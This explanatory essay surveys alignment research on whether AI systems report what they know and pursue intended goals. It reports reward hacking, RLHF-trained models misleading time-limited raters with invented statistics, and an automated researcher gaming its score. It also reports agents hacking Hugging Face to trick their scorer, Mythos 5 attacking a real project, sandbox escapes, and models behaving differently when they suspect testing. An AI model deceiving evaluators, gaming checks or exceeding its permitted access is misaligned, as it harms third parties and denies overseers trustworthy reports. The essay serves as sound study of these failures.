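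A model can also learn to pass a check without doing the task, which researchers call reward hacking. The security startup Gray Swan measured how often AI agents do this in 25 scenarios. According to TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems*, the rate was 0.8% for GPT-6.2 Astra, the lowest of any model, and 4.1% for Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Opus 5.5. Models from several other developers had rates of 10% or more. Even at 0.8%, an agent that met a hundred such opportunities a day would cheat almost once a day on average.

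Astra's low rate is consistent with Mowshowitz's complaint about the same model. A model can avoid exploiting known loopholes and still misjudge what a user wants, especially if its training rewarded whatever a grader liked.

### Answers that people judge in a hurry

People can judge many answers that a computer can't, but the judgements used in training are often quick. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied what happens when training rewards approval. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, people rate a model's answers and a reward model learns to imitate the ratings. Further training then adjusts the original model to earn high scores from the reward model.

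In one experiment by Wen and colleagues, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. Raters then had three minutes to decide which answer was right. In another experiment, raters had ten minutes to decide whether a model's program was correct, and could run it on tests they wrote themselves. The researchers never encouraged the models to mislead anyone. During training, they rewarded any program that passed the two simplest tests available, because a pilot study had found that raters wrote an average of 2.4 simple tests per program.

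They tried two reward models for the questions. One imitated judgements of this particular task, and the other imitated the general preferences of people who compare chatbots on a public website.

| | Questions, task-specific reward | Questions, general reward | Programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rise in approval (percentage points) | 6.0 | 9.4 | 14.3 |
| Raters' error rate before training | 42.9% | 40.8% | 31.3% |
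| Raters' error rate after training | 58.5% | 48.2% | 45.7% |
| Wrong answers accepted before training | 41.0% | 46.7% | 29.6% |
| Wrong answers accepted after training | 65.1% | 70.2% | 47.9% |

Approval rose in all three cases, but the models' answers were hardly more likely to be correct. In the first column, the raters ended up doing worse than chance.

After training, the models were better at defending wrong answers. They invented statistics that looked authoritative and contradicted themselves less often. Their programs were harder to read but passed the kinds of tests that raters wrote. One program passed every test its rater tried but only 26.8% of the full set, compared with 58.3% for a program written before the training. The raters spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them, so they were not being careless.

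When Wen and colleagues rewarded correct answers instead, the models became more accurate, and their wrong answers misled people far less often. So the trouble came from the reward, and reinforcement learning with a better reward avoided much of it. People could also judge these questions, since the answer key came from groups of three to five people who worked without a time limit. The translation therefore depends on the check that training actually uses, which may be much worse than the best check available.

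The models were small by today's standards, and the experiment covered only two kinds of task. But newer systems show signs of a related problem. In *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, Mowshowitz quotes OpenAI's finding that these two models were more likely than an earlier one to omit known obstacles when reporting on their work. Training on approval could encourage this, because a user who doesn't know about an obstacle has no reason to mark down a report that omits it.

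People who know a job well can be more demanding. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from the research organisation Epoch AI. None of the models, including the two that lead Epoch's index of AI capabilities, met the standard Epoch expects of its employees. The result doesn't show whether the models misunderstood the tasks or couldn't do them well enough, but the judges could see that the work fell short, and developers can train on judgements like that.

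### Students that know more than their teachers

Researchers can't score an experiment if nobody can judge the answers, so in 2023 Burns and colleagues studied a substitute called weak-to-strong generalisation. A weak model labels examples, a stronger model learns from those labels, and researchers who know the right answers check whether the stronger model outperforms the weak one. The weak model stands in for people, and the strong model for a system that knows more than they do.

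Harris, Corra and colleagues (2026) describe in *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* how the strong students corrected some of their teachers' mistakes without seeing the right answers. The students did better if they first had some unlabelled training related to the task. One explanation is that a strong model already has a concept of the right answer, so "answer correctly" may be easier to learn than "answer correctly except where this teacher goes wrong". If human labels work the same way, a few mistakes in them might do little harm.

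But the students also copied some of their teachers' errors. Harris and colleagues expect this to happen when the errors follow a simple pattern. For example, if raters tend to prefer answers that agree with them, "agree with the user" is a simple rule that fits many of the ratings. Friedl and colleagues similarly prove that a capable agent learns an evaluator's mistakes when it can predict them.

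A later study gave the search for better methods to AI agents. Anthropic's *Automated Alignment Researchers* (2026) describes how nine copies of Claude Opus 4.6 tried to improve the score

(student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

where the ceiling is how well the student would do if it had learned from correct labels. If the teacher gets 60% of questions right, the student 75% and the ceiling is 80%, the score is 0.75.

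Two human researchers spent seven days tuning four methods from earlier work and reached 0.23. After five more days, the agents had reached 0.97, at a cost of about $18,000. Their best method also scored 0.94 on mathematics and 0.47 on programming, neither of which the agents had worked on. Their second-best method scored 0.75 on mathematics but made the programming results worse. When Anthropic tried the best method on Claude Sonnet 4, a much larger model, it produced no statistically significant improvement, though this was a single trial with simple scoring.

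The agents reached the impressive score of 0.97 by trying ideas and receiving a score for each one. Calculating those scores requires the right answers, so there would be none to guide the search on questions that nobody can judge. Some agents also found ways around the problem. One noticed that the most common answer to a maths question was usually correct, so it ignored the teacher and had the student pick that answer every time. People still understood what the agents were doing, so Anthropic was able to catch and disqualify such entries.

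### Describing a better judge

Harris and colleagues propose evaluation-conditioned training as a possible approach to eliciting latent knowledge. Each training example includes a description of the person or program judging it, to indicate how good the feedback is. After training, the model receives a description of a better judge than any it has seen. They hope the model has learned how its answers should vary with the judge, and can work out what an ideal judge would reward.

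They first tested the method on political writing. They trained a small Llama model only on biased articles, written from four points of view ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. When each article came with a correct description of its slant, and the trained model was then asked for unbiased writing, it was even-handed on 64.8% of new pairs of prompts. The figure was 49.8% without descriptions and 49.4% with randomly assigned ones. The original model, before this training, scored 82.0%, though it refused requests more often. The method therefore undid only part of the damage from the biased articles.

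The second experiment used sums with one-digit numbers. A user proposed an answer, and a model had to say whether it was correct. If the user's answer was wrong, the model earned 1 point for saying so and s points for agreeing. If the answer was right, it earned nothing for disagreeing and the larger of 1 and s for agreeing. The number s represents how easily the judge is swayed by flattery. During training it ranged from 0.5 to 1.5, so some judges gave more points for flattery than for the truth.

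Harris and colleagues then told the model that its judge couldn't be swayed at all, a condition absent from its training. It wrongly agreed with users 21.6% of the time on average, compared with 47.9% for a model trained without descriptions. Its accuracy rose from 51.5% to 73.8%. These averages combine six training runs in which the method worked and three in which it failed.

In the runs that worked, training had included judges who rewarded the truth more than others did, so the model only had to continue a trend. Someone trying to catch tampering she can't detect herself can't provide the examples that would establish that trend. She would also have to describe how her own feedback is wrong, including flaws she doesn't know about. The phrase "an ideal judge" needs translating too. A model might interpret it as a very careful person and answer as that person would, even when a new kind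 of tampering would fool that person.

### AI systems that do and judge alignment research

If training rewards whatever someone can check, AI systems should be good at the parts of alignment research that have clear measurements. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) found that they are. Agents running Claude Opus 4.8 tried to reduce ten failures, including flattery, deception and compliance with disguised harmful requests, in small open models. Each failure had three to five tests. On each test, the score was the share of the gap between the original model's result and a perfect result that the new training closed. The overall score was the geometric mean of the test scores, so a method got zero if any test showed no improvement.

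Five agents worked on each failure for up to 48 hours, trying many methods and reading one another's results. For all ten failures, their top methods also improved results on a test they had never seen. The methods the researchers selected still worked on models up to 4.7 times as large. The agents needed several tests, because methods they developed against just one did not generalise.

For comparison, 28 safety researchers with an average of 2.5 years' experience proposed 30 ideas covering seven of the failures, with up to eight hours for each idea. The agents' best method beat the best human idea on all seven failures, and took 6.4 hours on average to do so. Starting the agents off with human ideas didn't help. Chen and colleagues don't treat this as a direct contest, because the humans couldn't revise their ideas after seeing results, while the agents' best method was selected from roughly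 150 attempts.

Chen and colleagues also had Claude Sonnet 5 create training data for an early version of the more capable Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of its alignment training. The resulting model scored 65% on an automated audit of the ten failures, compared with 72% for the released model. This suggests that a model can help align a stronger one, at least on failures that an audit can measure. But they chose this work because success was measurable, and they name eliciting latent knowledge as an example of the harder kind of task they left out.

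Judging research proposals is closer to that harder kind. In *TASTE*, Baig, Joren and Benton (2026) asked AI safety researchers to rate proposals for experiments, discuss their disagreements in pairs, and revise their ratings. They kept 92 pairs of proposals whose ratings were confident and far apart. Other researchers would have agreed with the resulting preferences an estimated 77% of the time. The best model, Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Most models did about as well as chance, including Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6-Sol, which were among the best on general tests of AI agents.

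With only 92 pairs, each model's score is uncertain by about ten percentage points. The comparison also favours the humans. A reader on the forum LessWrong pointed out that the researchers had talked to each other before settling on their ratings, which the models could not do. One of the creators of *TASTE* agreed that it would be fairer to say the models did worse than pairs of researchers after a discussion. Before the discussions, researchers' preferences matched their colleagues' only 53% of the time.

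That low figure shows that the task is hard for people too. Nobody ran the proposed experiments to see which were worthwhile, so the benchmark's answer key is only expert opinion. A model could therefore earn a perfect score by predicting what experts would say, as a human simulator does. Its score wouldn't show whether it could recognise a good proposal that the experts had underrated.

### Checkability or alignment?

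AI agents did well on alignment problems with good tests, and models did poorly at judging proposals, where there was no test, so these results don't divide neatly into capability and alignment. The weakness also appears outside safety research. *IdeaTaste* (2026) compared more than 90,000 AI-written proposals in four research areas with papers that people published the following year. In blind reviews by experts, the AI proposals came closest to the human papers in presentation, which a reader can judge immediately, and fell furthest behind in expected success, which takes an experiment to confirm.

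The *TASTE* researcher who answered readers' questions treats these as two separate distinctions. Research can be easy or hard to verify, and it can concern safety or capabilities. Combining them gives four kinds of task:

| | Easy to check | Hard to check at the time |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Proving a formal theorem | Choosing a promising line of research |
| Alignment | Reducing flattery on a test | Getting honest reports of undetectable tampering |

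The argument for replacing the split claim is that the columns predict these results better than the rows. On this view, training improves the translation wherever someone can check it, and research taste and honest reporting are both hard to train because the translation is hard to check.

A defender of the split claim can answer that feedback on capability is often delayed, but feedback on the translation sometimes never comes. A bad line of research eventually produces disappointing results, but after an undetectable theft, no later evidence will contradict a report that the diamond is safe. In the example of the agent that was supposed to delete the backups, the woman will discover the missing tax records when she needs them. But if the agent says it has also erased the copies on a server she can't access, she may never find out whether it did.

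The same difference affects alignment research. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) distinguish failing to find a way to align the next system from wrongly believing one has been found. In the first case, developers know they have a problem and can wait. In the second, the people and the AI systems helping them have missed the same errors, so the developers go ahead. Bowkis and colleagues think this could happen even if no AI system is trying to sabotage the work, because much alignment research consists of vague tasks that are hard to supervise.

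A defender could also use the experiment by Wen and colleagues to make the stronger claim that more training on approval might widen the gap between what a system knows and what it tells people. In that experiment, training on approval failed to improve the translation and made wrong answers harder to recognise, so people who relied on their own judgement were worse off than before.

These answers seem right about the hardest cases, but under them ordinary training still produces much of the translation that people use every day. The unsolved part is limited to questions on which neither people nor later events will ever correct the system. Better checks can reduce that part. Raters with more time would have caught many of the mistakes in Wen and colleagues' experiment, and AI assistants might help them catch more. How much remains unsolved depends on whether people's ability to check answers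 grows as fast as the systems' ability to produce answers that need checking.

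## Whether representing human values leads a system to pursue them

A con artist has to understand what his victim wants and fears, often better than her friends do, and he uses that understanding to rob her. An AI system could likewise have an accurate model of human values and use it only to predict people or to get something from them.

People can rely on a system's concept of human values only if the network represents those values, someone has found the representation, and the representation governs what the system does. A network can represent a concept that no probe finds. People can also find a concept that has little influence on behaviour, just as a patient can know the risks of smoking and still smoke. Training might make the right concept govern behaviour without anyone having found it, but developers would then have only the system's behaviour as evidence, and a system with a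 different goal might behave the same way in every case they checked.

Some researchers think that only the last of the three was ever hard. Yudkowsky took this view in his exchange with Barnett, and an old slogan for it is "the genie knows but doesn't care." If that's right, even a perfect translation between human and AI concepts wouldn't make a system safe. It would still be useful, because anyone who wants a concept to govern a system's behaviour, or to check whether it does, has to know which concept it is.

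### The cheese and the corner

In an early demonstration of the gap between knowledge and goals, Langosco and colleagues trained a network to find a piece of cheese in a maze. During training, the cheese was always somewhere in a five-by-five block of squares at the top right. When the researchers later put it elsewhere, the network still moved through the mazes skilfully, but it often went past the cheese to the top-right corner. This is called goal misgeneralisation. A system keeps its abilities in new conditions but uses them for a goal its developers didn't intend. Heading for the top right had led to the cheese throughout training, so the rewards did little to distinguish the goal of reaching the corner from the goal of finding the cheese.

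Mini, Grietzer and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Controlling a Maze-Solving Policy Network*, looked for where this network represents the cheese's location. About halfway through the network's calculation, its activations form 128 grids, each roughly matching the maze's layout. Eleven of these grids had high values near the cheese, and when the researchers moved the cheese, the high values moved too. To test whether the network used this information, they replaced the eleven grids with ones recorded in other mazes. The network's preferred move at a crucial junction changed in 40% of cases when the cheese was in a different place in the other maze, but in only 11% when it was in the same place.

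The network represented the cheese, and the researchers found that representation, but it only partly controlled the network's behavior. In about 5,000 mazes where the network had to choose between the cheese and the corner, it chose the cheese about 71% of the time, and more often when the cheese was close to the junction. Mini and colleagues conclude that the network had more than one goal and that its surroundings affected which one it pursued.

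Developers could have prevented this failure by moving the cheese around during training. They knew what cheese was and could see where the network went. With human values, it's much harder to list the accidental patterns that training should break up, and some of them may involve cases that people can't judge.

### Bad code and broad misconduct

Language models learn about good and bad conduct from human writing, so training might be able to draw on a general concept of either. In 2025, Betley and colleagues found unexpected evidence that it can. They fine-tuned GPT-4o on 6,000 programming requests, each answered with code containing security flaws. Afterwards, the model gave malicious answers to questions unrelated to programming, a result they called emergent misalignment.

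Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2025), in the OpenAI study *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, got the same effect without code by training the model on bad advice about health, law, personal finance and several other subjects. When asked for ten quick ways to make money, a model trained on bad advice about car maintenance gave robbing a bank, starting a Ponzi scheme and counterfeiting money as its first three suggestions. Subtly wrong advice had a slightly stronger effect than obviously wrong advice, and correct advice had none. The effect was about as strong in a version of GPT-4o that had never had safety training, so it didn't depend on undoing that training.

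Gradient descent strengthens whatever makes the training answers more likely. If those answers are bad advice about cars, the model could learn to give bad advice only about cars. It could also learn to act like one of the liars, cynics or villains described in its earlier training data, since that makes bad advice about cars more likely too. If the second change is easier to make, the model will also act like a villain when asked about other subjects, such as money.

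Wang and colleagues found signs of this inside the model. They trained a sparse autoencoder with 2.1 million features on GPT-4o's activations and compared how active each feature was before and after training on bad answers. From the 1,000 features whose activity had risen most, they selected the ten with the strongest influence on misconduct. The most influential, which they named the "toxic persona", was most active on quotations from morally questionable characters. Adding this feature to the original model's activations made it misbehave, and subtracting it from the misaligned models made them behave better. Several other features involved sarcasm, including sarcastic bad advice.

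In another experiment, the researchers trained o3-mini, a reasoning model, with reinforcement learning. Its only feedback was a score for each answer it wrote, with higher scores for incorrect answers. This also led to broad misalignment, even though a score contains far less information than an example of a bad answer. Wang and colleagues take this as a sign that training drew on something the model already represented. In its written reasoning, the model sometimes referred to itself as having a "bad boy" persona.

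Later studies support this explanation. *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) identified the relevant part of the activations before any narrow training and compared its effects with those of randomly chosen directions, which is better evidence of a cause than a feature picked out only after a model has become misaligned. In *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026) tried different training schedules to see whether a model could learn a narrow task equally well with less damage elsewhere, but had no clear success. They also found that some questions brought out much worse answers than others, and that the model's activations on a question before the narrow training helped predict how badly it would answer afterwards.

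### Two readings of emergent misalignment

On a hopeful reading, language models have general concepts of good and bad conduct, and a little training can make the good ones govern behaviour. Wang and colleagues took a model that had become misaligned through training on insecure code and trained it on about 120 examples of secure code, which reduced its rate of misaligned answers to 0.1%. A similar amount of correct health advice reduced the rate to 0.5%, although the insecure code had nothing to do with health. The health training should not have worked if the model had to learn every kind of good conduct separately.

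This is evidence that training can instil more than unrelated habits. It also weakens Bensinger's argument that preferences are harder to instil than knowledge, because these models seem to have something like a common core of conduct that many different examples can correct, at least for conduct that people write about.

The same facts also support a more worrying reading. Betley and colleagues trained a model to write insecure code, and it began giving malicious answers to unrelated questions. They didn't choose the concept that training strengthened, and identifying it took further research. The same could happen to developers who accidentally reward bad answers. Wang and colleagues found that models became misaligned when a quarter of the health advice or three quarters of the code in their training data was wrong. They also warn that if models learn to cheat in ways people can't detect,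 the cheating could spread into wider misconduct. In a preliminary experiment, a model that had learned to cheat on real coding problems showed no misalignment on their main test, but it was more deceptive and more willing to sabotage oversight.

Locating the concept gave Wang and colleagues some warning. The toxic persona became more active when only 5% of the training data was bad, while the behavioural tests still found nothing wrong. This is one of the better results for sparse autoencoders, and it shows how a partial translation could be useful even if it isn't used for control. But the researchers already knew what kind of misconduct they were looking for, had questions that brought it out, and were comparing two versions of a model only a short period of training apart.

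The ten features also don't represent a single concept of evil. Strengthening the toxic persona led to more recommendations of illegal acts but not to more factual errors, whereas one of the sarcasm features did cause factual errors. A persona is a kind of character that people have written about, so a model that plays an honest character will probably behave well where writers and readers know what honesty requires. It's less clear what playing that character would involve in the hardest SmartVault cases.

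### Agents that knew better

Several incidents in 2026 provided evidence about whether capable agents act on what they know about right and wrong. In July, OpenAI agents taking a test of hacking skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated had found a way to exchange messages, and about 700 of them joined the attack. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) examined their written reasoning to find out why.

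Many of the agents had been given unintentionally impossible tasks, and they wanted to trick the program that scored them. Of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 wanted information about the scoring program or access to it, 89 were looking for solutions or records of earlier attempts, and 21 wanted to help the other agents. An agent could have more than one motive.

The agents generally understood that the attack was outside their task. Some considered whether it was ethical, and at least one refused to take part. But METR found that these concerns rarely changed what agents did. One agent reasoned that attacking outside systems wasn't an intended part of the test, but that it should continue because its task was impossible and its peers were doing the same. A search of all the reasoning available to METR found at most six agents that considered alerting a human, and none that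 alerted one.

METR relied heavily on AI models to classify this reasoning and had little time to check the classifications, so the exact counts may be wrong. Written reasoning may also leave out some of an agent's reasons. But the agents that described the attack as out of scope must have had some representation of what their developers wanted, so their failure was mostly one of motive.

In another incident that month, Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 attacked a real software project after failing to solve a test in the intended way. *Anthropic's Mythos 5 ignored risks, targeted real GitHub project in test* (Kumari) reports that the UK AI Security Institute investigated and found that the model kept going even when told that its target was a real person with no connection to the test, and that it often acknowledged it might cause harm. When Anthropic replayed the episode from a certain point,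 Mythos 5 started the attack in 83% of runs, compared with 0 to 13% for three other models. The safeguards Anthropic uses in its generally available models had been switched off.

The institute also found that Mythos 5 often treated real targets as simulated to justify its actions. This makes it harder to separate knowledge from motive, because a system with a motive to continue may talk itself out of what it knows. Similarly, a person who wants to keep a wallet he found may persuade himself that its owner must be rich.

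Anthropic reports that Mythos 5 sometimes took reckless or destructive actions to achieve a user's goals, and that analyses of its internal workings indicated that it represented these actions as transgressive at the time. This suggests that the actions weren't just the result of confusion. In those cases, researchers located the relevant concept in the network, but representing it didn't stop the model from acting.

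Not every incident fits this pattern. SC Media's *Anthropic finds 4th real-world attack by Claude agent, details models’ ‘biased reasoning’* describes an early version of Claude Opus 4.6 that attacked an outside organisation's computer in January 2026. The model had tried to abandon its broken task eight times and seems to have believed that the computer was part of the exercise. It considered that the target might be an unrelated third party in only 1% of its reasoning passages. A better understanding of its situation might have prevented this attack, whereas Mythos 5 continued after being told the truth.

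By November, Anthropic's models were doing much better on a related test. Help Net Security's *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* (2026) describes how the company gave models more than 1,800 tasks in a sandbox (a sealed-off environment) that it had deliberately weakened. Most of the tasks could be solved only by escaping. Mythos 5 used files or credentials from outside the sandbox in 39% of the scenarios, Mythos 5.1 in 21%, and Mythos 5.2 in 3.1%.

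Since Mythos 5 apparently already recognised its own misconduct, most of this improvement probably came from a change in what governs the models' behaviour. If so, developers can make real progress on models' motives within a few months, at least for misconduct they can detect and test for.

But Mythos 5.2 also voiced suspicion more often than other recent Claude models that it was being tested, and Anthropic says this makes its behaviour in real use harder to predict. A low score on the sandbox test could come from a model that cares about staying within its limits or from one that stays within them only when it thinks someone is checking. The second model would be like a human simulator, except that it would choose its actions, rather than its answers, according to what evaluators would see. The suspicion alone doesn't show that Mythos 5.2 is such a model, but the sandbox score can't rule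 it out.

### Retargeting the search

If training can't be trusted to make the right concept govern a system, perhaps researchers could locate the concept and make it the goal of the system's search for plans themselves. Wentworth sets out this idea, called retargeting the search, in *How To Go From Interpretability To Alignment*.

A car's navigation system shows how this might work. It stores a destination in memory and can find a route to any destination stored there. Someone who could locate that place in memory and knew the system's address format could send the car anywhere without redesigning the route finder. Without knowing the format, they might send it to the wrong town. Solving ontology identification would be like learning the format.

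The proposal assumes that the system has a concept close enough to the desired goal, in a form people can find, and that it has a general search process that will work for whatever goal it's given. If both assumptions hold, Wentworth argues, retargeting would completely solve inner alignment, the problem of getting a system to pursue the goal its developers chose instead of one that training happened to produce.

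Developers would still have to choose a good goal. Wentworth expects that they would have to compose it from the system's concepts, because the system probably won't already have a concept for it. He guesses that "what the user intends" will be easier to express than "human values". Developers would probably also have to repeat the procedure during training, since the system might otherwise become dangerous before they used it. He doesn't consider the method robust enough to try on a superintelligence, because aiming one at a slightly wrong goal could be disastrous.

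Most objections in the comments concerned the assumption about search. The chess program Stockfish does search, but it's fast because it also relies on many shortcuts useful only for winning. If its goal were instead to have as many pawns as possible, those shortcuts would no longer help, and its stored table of endgames would be useless. Training favours shortcuts because they save computation. A system retargeted at human welfare might therefore pursue it much less effectively than it pursued its old goal, and lose out to unaltered systems.

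Wentworth replied that most of the danger will come from general systems, which can't rely as heavily on shortcuts for a single goal. He pointed out that people take on new goals all the time. Within a couple of years, one man he knew had to find housing for 13 people at two days' notice, moderate online debates and get books shipped abroad by Christmas. A commenter asked what researchers would replace in a mind like that, since some other part must decide which goal to search for next. Wentworth answered that they would replace only the top-level goal, and the system would keep setting itself smaller goals to reach it. The commenter accepted that a trained system could be built this way, but still expected search to play a smaller part in real ones.

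Some evidence indicates that networks learn to plan. *Interpreting Emergent Planning in Model-Free Reinforcement Learning* (2025) studied a network that plays Sokoban, a puzzle in which the player pushes boxes onto marked squares. The network appeared to form plans internally, and when it planned to push two boxes onto the same square, it changed the plan for one of them. This suggests that the network was evaluating the consequences of its plans, but it doesn't show that anyone could give the network a different goal.

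The maze network is the closest thing to a test of retargeting. Mini and colleagues chose a square in the maze and changed one of the 32,768 activations at the layer they studied, setting it to a high value at the position corresponding to that square. The network often went towards the chosen square instead of the real cheese. In mazes of 13 by 13 squares, its average probability of taking each step of the direct path to a chosen square was 0.65 when they edited one of the cheese-tracking grids and 0.70 when they edited all eleven.

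The edits gave only partial control. Squares far from the usual path to the top-right corner were hard to target, and moving the cheese itself worked better than any edit, so the network must have had other ways of tracking cheese that the researchers hadn't found. The experiment also avoided most of the translation problem, because the goal was a location and the grids were already laid out like the maze. No edit of that kind would be available for a goal like honesty. Subtracting the toxic persona from a language model comes closer, but it changes the model's general behavior and doesn't give it a goal to plan for.

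People already retarget language models in a much simpler way, by giving them instructions in English. The model translates the instructions into its own concepts, usually well. But an instruction doesn't remove the model's other motives. The agents that attacked Hugging Face understood their instructions well enough to know that they were going beyond them.

### How human-like safe motives need to be

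Even if researchers could choose which concept governs a system, it might not match the human concept exactly. In an essay on Yudkowsky and Soares's *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, the philosopher Joe Carlsmith considers how much this would matter. He grants that current methods are unlikely to get a system's long-term goals exactly right, and that if a superintelligence optimised the world as hard as it could for slightly wrong long-term goals, the result would be roughly worthless to people. But he thinks developers need systems that follow instructions and turn down chances to go rogue, such as chances to resist shutdown or seize power, rather than a system that optimises the world in this way.

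Motives of this kind apply to actions more than to outcomes. An honest woman avoids telling lies herself. She isn't trying to minimise the number of lies in the world, so she won't tell one today to prevent five next week. Carlsmith wants AI systems to treat instructions similarly. A system should follow its current instruction, even if doing so means someone will switch it off and it will follow no instructions later.

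He thinks such motives can tolerate some error. Suppose one AI is motivated by honesty and another by "schmonesty", a concept that matched honesty throughout training but differs from it in some unusual cases. If honesty would keep the first AI safe, schmonesty may keep the second one safe too, as long as the two concepts agree in the situations the AI actually encounters. Similarly, two people can disagree about whether a surprise party involves lying and still trust each other with money.

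Carlsmith compares this with recognising cats. Image classifiers make some mistakes that no person would make, which suggests that their concept of a cat is a little alien, but they are still reliable enough to use on new pictures. Producing the most cat-like image possible would require a much closer match to human concepts, because a search for extremes tends to find the places where two concepts differ. He thinks rejecting rogue actions is more like recognising cats.

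He also has a reason to expect the concepts to be fairly close. Evolution couldn't have made people care directly about spreading their genes, because until recently nobody had the concept. Language models learn what people mean by honesty and helpfulness early in training, before developers start shaping their behaviour, so developers can use those concepts. The experiments on emergent misalignment support this, although they show that the concept of a villain is available as well.

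Carlsmith names two main ways motives like these could fail. They might be too weak, so that the system is reluctant to lie but does it anyway when enough is at stake. Or the system might find a way to reach the same goal that its motives don't rule out, a problem known as the nearest unblocked neighbour.

The Hugging Face agents showed signs of both. Most of those that had doubts about the attack still took part in it. One agent suggested to the others that they email the owner of a private dataset to ask for access. Another vetoed this as social engineering and apparently advised getting the data directly from Hugging Face, which the agents were doing by hacking. The scruple was real and changed what the agents did, but it didn't stop the hacking, which was the larger wrong.

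This also weakens the comparison with cats. In ordinary use, nobody searches for cat pictures that will fool the classifier, but a system pursuing a difficult goal searches for plans that its own scruples will allow. The harder it searches, the more likely it is to find a plan that schmonesty permits but honesty wouldn't. Carlsmith responds that people can also limit a system's opportunities. He is most hopeful about systems of intermediate ability, which could help with alignment research before anyone has to trust a system that could take over in many ways.

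His comparison also assumes that the training examples are labelled correctly, and that the system isn't behaving well just to mislead the people who train it. If either assumption fails, good behaviour in training is much weaker evidence about behaviour elsewhere. Undetectable tampering violates the first, and a model that suspects it's being tested makes the second harder to check. Carlsmith thinks it would be extremely dangerous to rely on the alien motives of systems smarter than people. If early systems have to be trusted in this way, he wants developers to move on to something better as quickly as they can.

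## What happens to a system's goals when its concepts change

A correct translation of an AI system's concepts could stop working if those concepts later change. Researchers might find the system's concept of a diamond and tie a goal to it, but the system may keep learning until that concept has shifted, split in two or disappeared. A similar problem arises when a town bans vehicles from its park and people later start riding electric scooters there. The word "vehicle" seemed clear to the council, which was thinking of cars and motorbikes, but now the park keeper has to decide whether the ban covers scooters.

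### Carrying a goal from one model to another

De Blanc named ontological crises in a 2011 paper and proposed a way to resolve them. Programmers would define a goal in a simple model they had written. Before anyone switched the agent on, a program would carry the goal over to every other model the agent might adopt.

His procedure works on models with a finite number of hidden states. At each step, the agent acts, the world moves to a new state, and the agent gets a sensor reading. For each action x, a table Tˣ gives the probability of moving from any state to any other. A second table, A, gives the probability of each reading in each state. The old model has tables T₀ˣ and A₀, and the new model has T₁ˣ and A₁. Both models have the same actions and possible readings.

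The link between the models is a function φ, which takes a state of the new model and gives a probability for each old state it might correspond to. The value of a new state is then an average of the old values:

U₁(new state) = Σ φ(old state | new state) · U₀(old state)

To choose φ, de Blanc adds a second function, φ⁻¹, that translates in the other direction, and requires that each model can stand in for the other. Suppose the agent translates a new state into the old model, predicts there what an action will do, and translates the result back. It should get nearly the same answer as it would by predicting in the new model directly. The readings should match too. A program therefore looks for the φ and φ⁻¹ that minimise

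Σₓ D(T₁ˣ ‖ φ⁻¹T₀ˣφ) + D(A₁ ‖ A₀φ) + Σₓ D(T₀ˣ ‖ φT₁ˣφ⁻¹) + D(A₀ ‖ A₁φ⁻¹)

where D(P ‖ Q) measures how badly the probabilities in Q approximate those in P, and is zero when they match.

In de Blanc's example, an agent believes it is in a corridor of four squares. It can step left or right and can see only whether it is at the left end, the right end or neither. Its goal is to stand at the right end. Then it discovers that the corridor has five squares. The second column below gives the best φ that de Blanc's program found in ten runs, each started from random values. The last column uses the same φ for a different goal, standing on the third of the original four squares.

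| New square | Corresponding old square | Value if the goal was the right end | Value if the goal was the third square |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 2 or 3, about equally likely | 0 | 0.5 |
| 4 | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| 5 | 4 | 1 | 0 |

For de Blanc's goal, the procedure gives the obvious answer. For the other goal, it sends the agent to the fourth square, which may be wrong. The old third square was both one step from the right end and two steps from the left end, but no square in the longer corridor is both. The fourth square is correct if the agent was supposed to stand beside a door at the right end, but if it was supposed to stand under a lamp two steps from the left end, it should go to the new third square. The old goal doesn't include the reason for choosing that square, so no mapping between the models can recover the reason.

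The procedure also has trouble when sensors can be fooled. Suppose the old model has two states, "diamond present" and "diamond gone", and the new model adds a third, in which a fake looks the same as the diamond to every sensor. To match the readings, φ has to map this third state to "diamond present", so the fake gets the full value of a diamond.

De Blanc called his method ad hoc. It takes too much computation for large models, and he left open how to handle continuous models, time steps of different lengths, and agents that get new sensors. He also suggested studying how people reinterpret their own values when their understanding of the world changes.

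### Whether a learning system has such crises

An agent has an ontological crisis in de Blanc's sense only when it replaces its model and keeps its goal. A critic of this line of work pointed out that an agent whose hypotheses and goal use the same fixed vocabulary can never abandon that vocabulary. When it learns surprising facts, it either grows more confused or finds a way to describe them in the old terms, as AIXI-atomic does with quantum physics. Its goal still applies to every hypothesis it considers, though perhaps no longer as its designers intended.

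People seem to do something in between. A physicist knows that a table is mostly empty space, but she still puts her cup on it. She keeps her everyday concepts and uses physics only where she needs it, so she never has to work out which arrangements of particles count as pain or pleasure.

Trained networks don't fit either description. They have no fixed vocabulary, and usually no separate goal written in terms of one. Further training changes the parameters that represent the world together with those that determine actions, so a network's motives may change along with its concepts, though not necessarily in the way people would want.

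One researcher who listed possible failures thought an AI would be most dangerous if its new goal resembled the old one with a lot of noise added, because people might not notice the difference. He expected an agent to be fairly safe if its goal became so scrambled that nothing the agent did could affect how well it met that goal. Commenters disagreed, arguing that such an agent might gather resources on the small chance that it could make a difference after all, or that one of its parts, such as its memory manager, might keep pursuing its own narrow task and end up in control.

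Researchers can't yet directly measure these shifts in a network's goals, but they can measure whether a concept stays where they found it in the network's activations. This matters for anyone who relies on a probe or an edit to those activations.

### How concepts move during training

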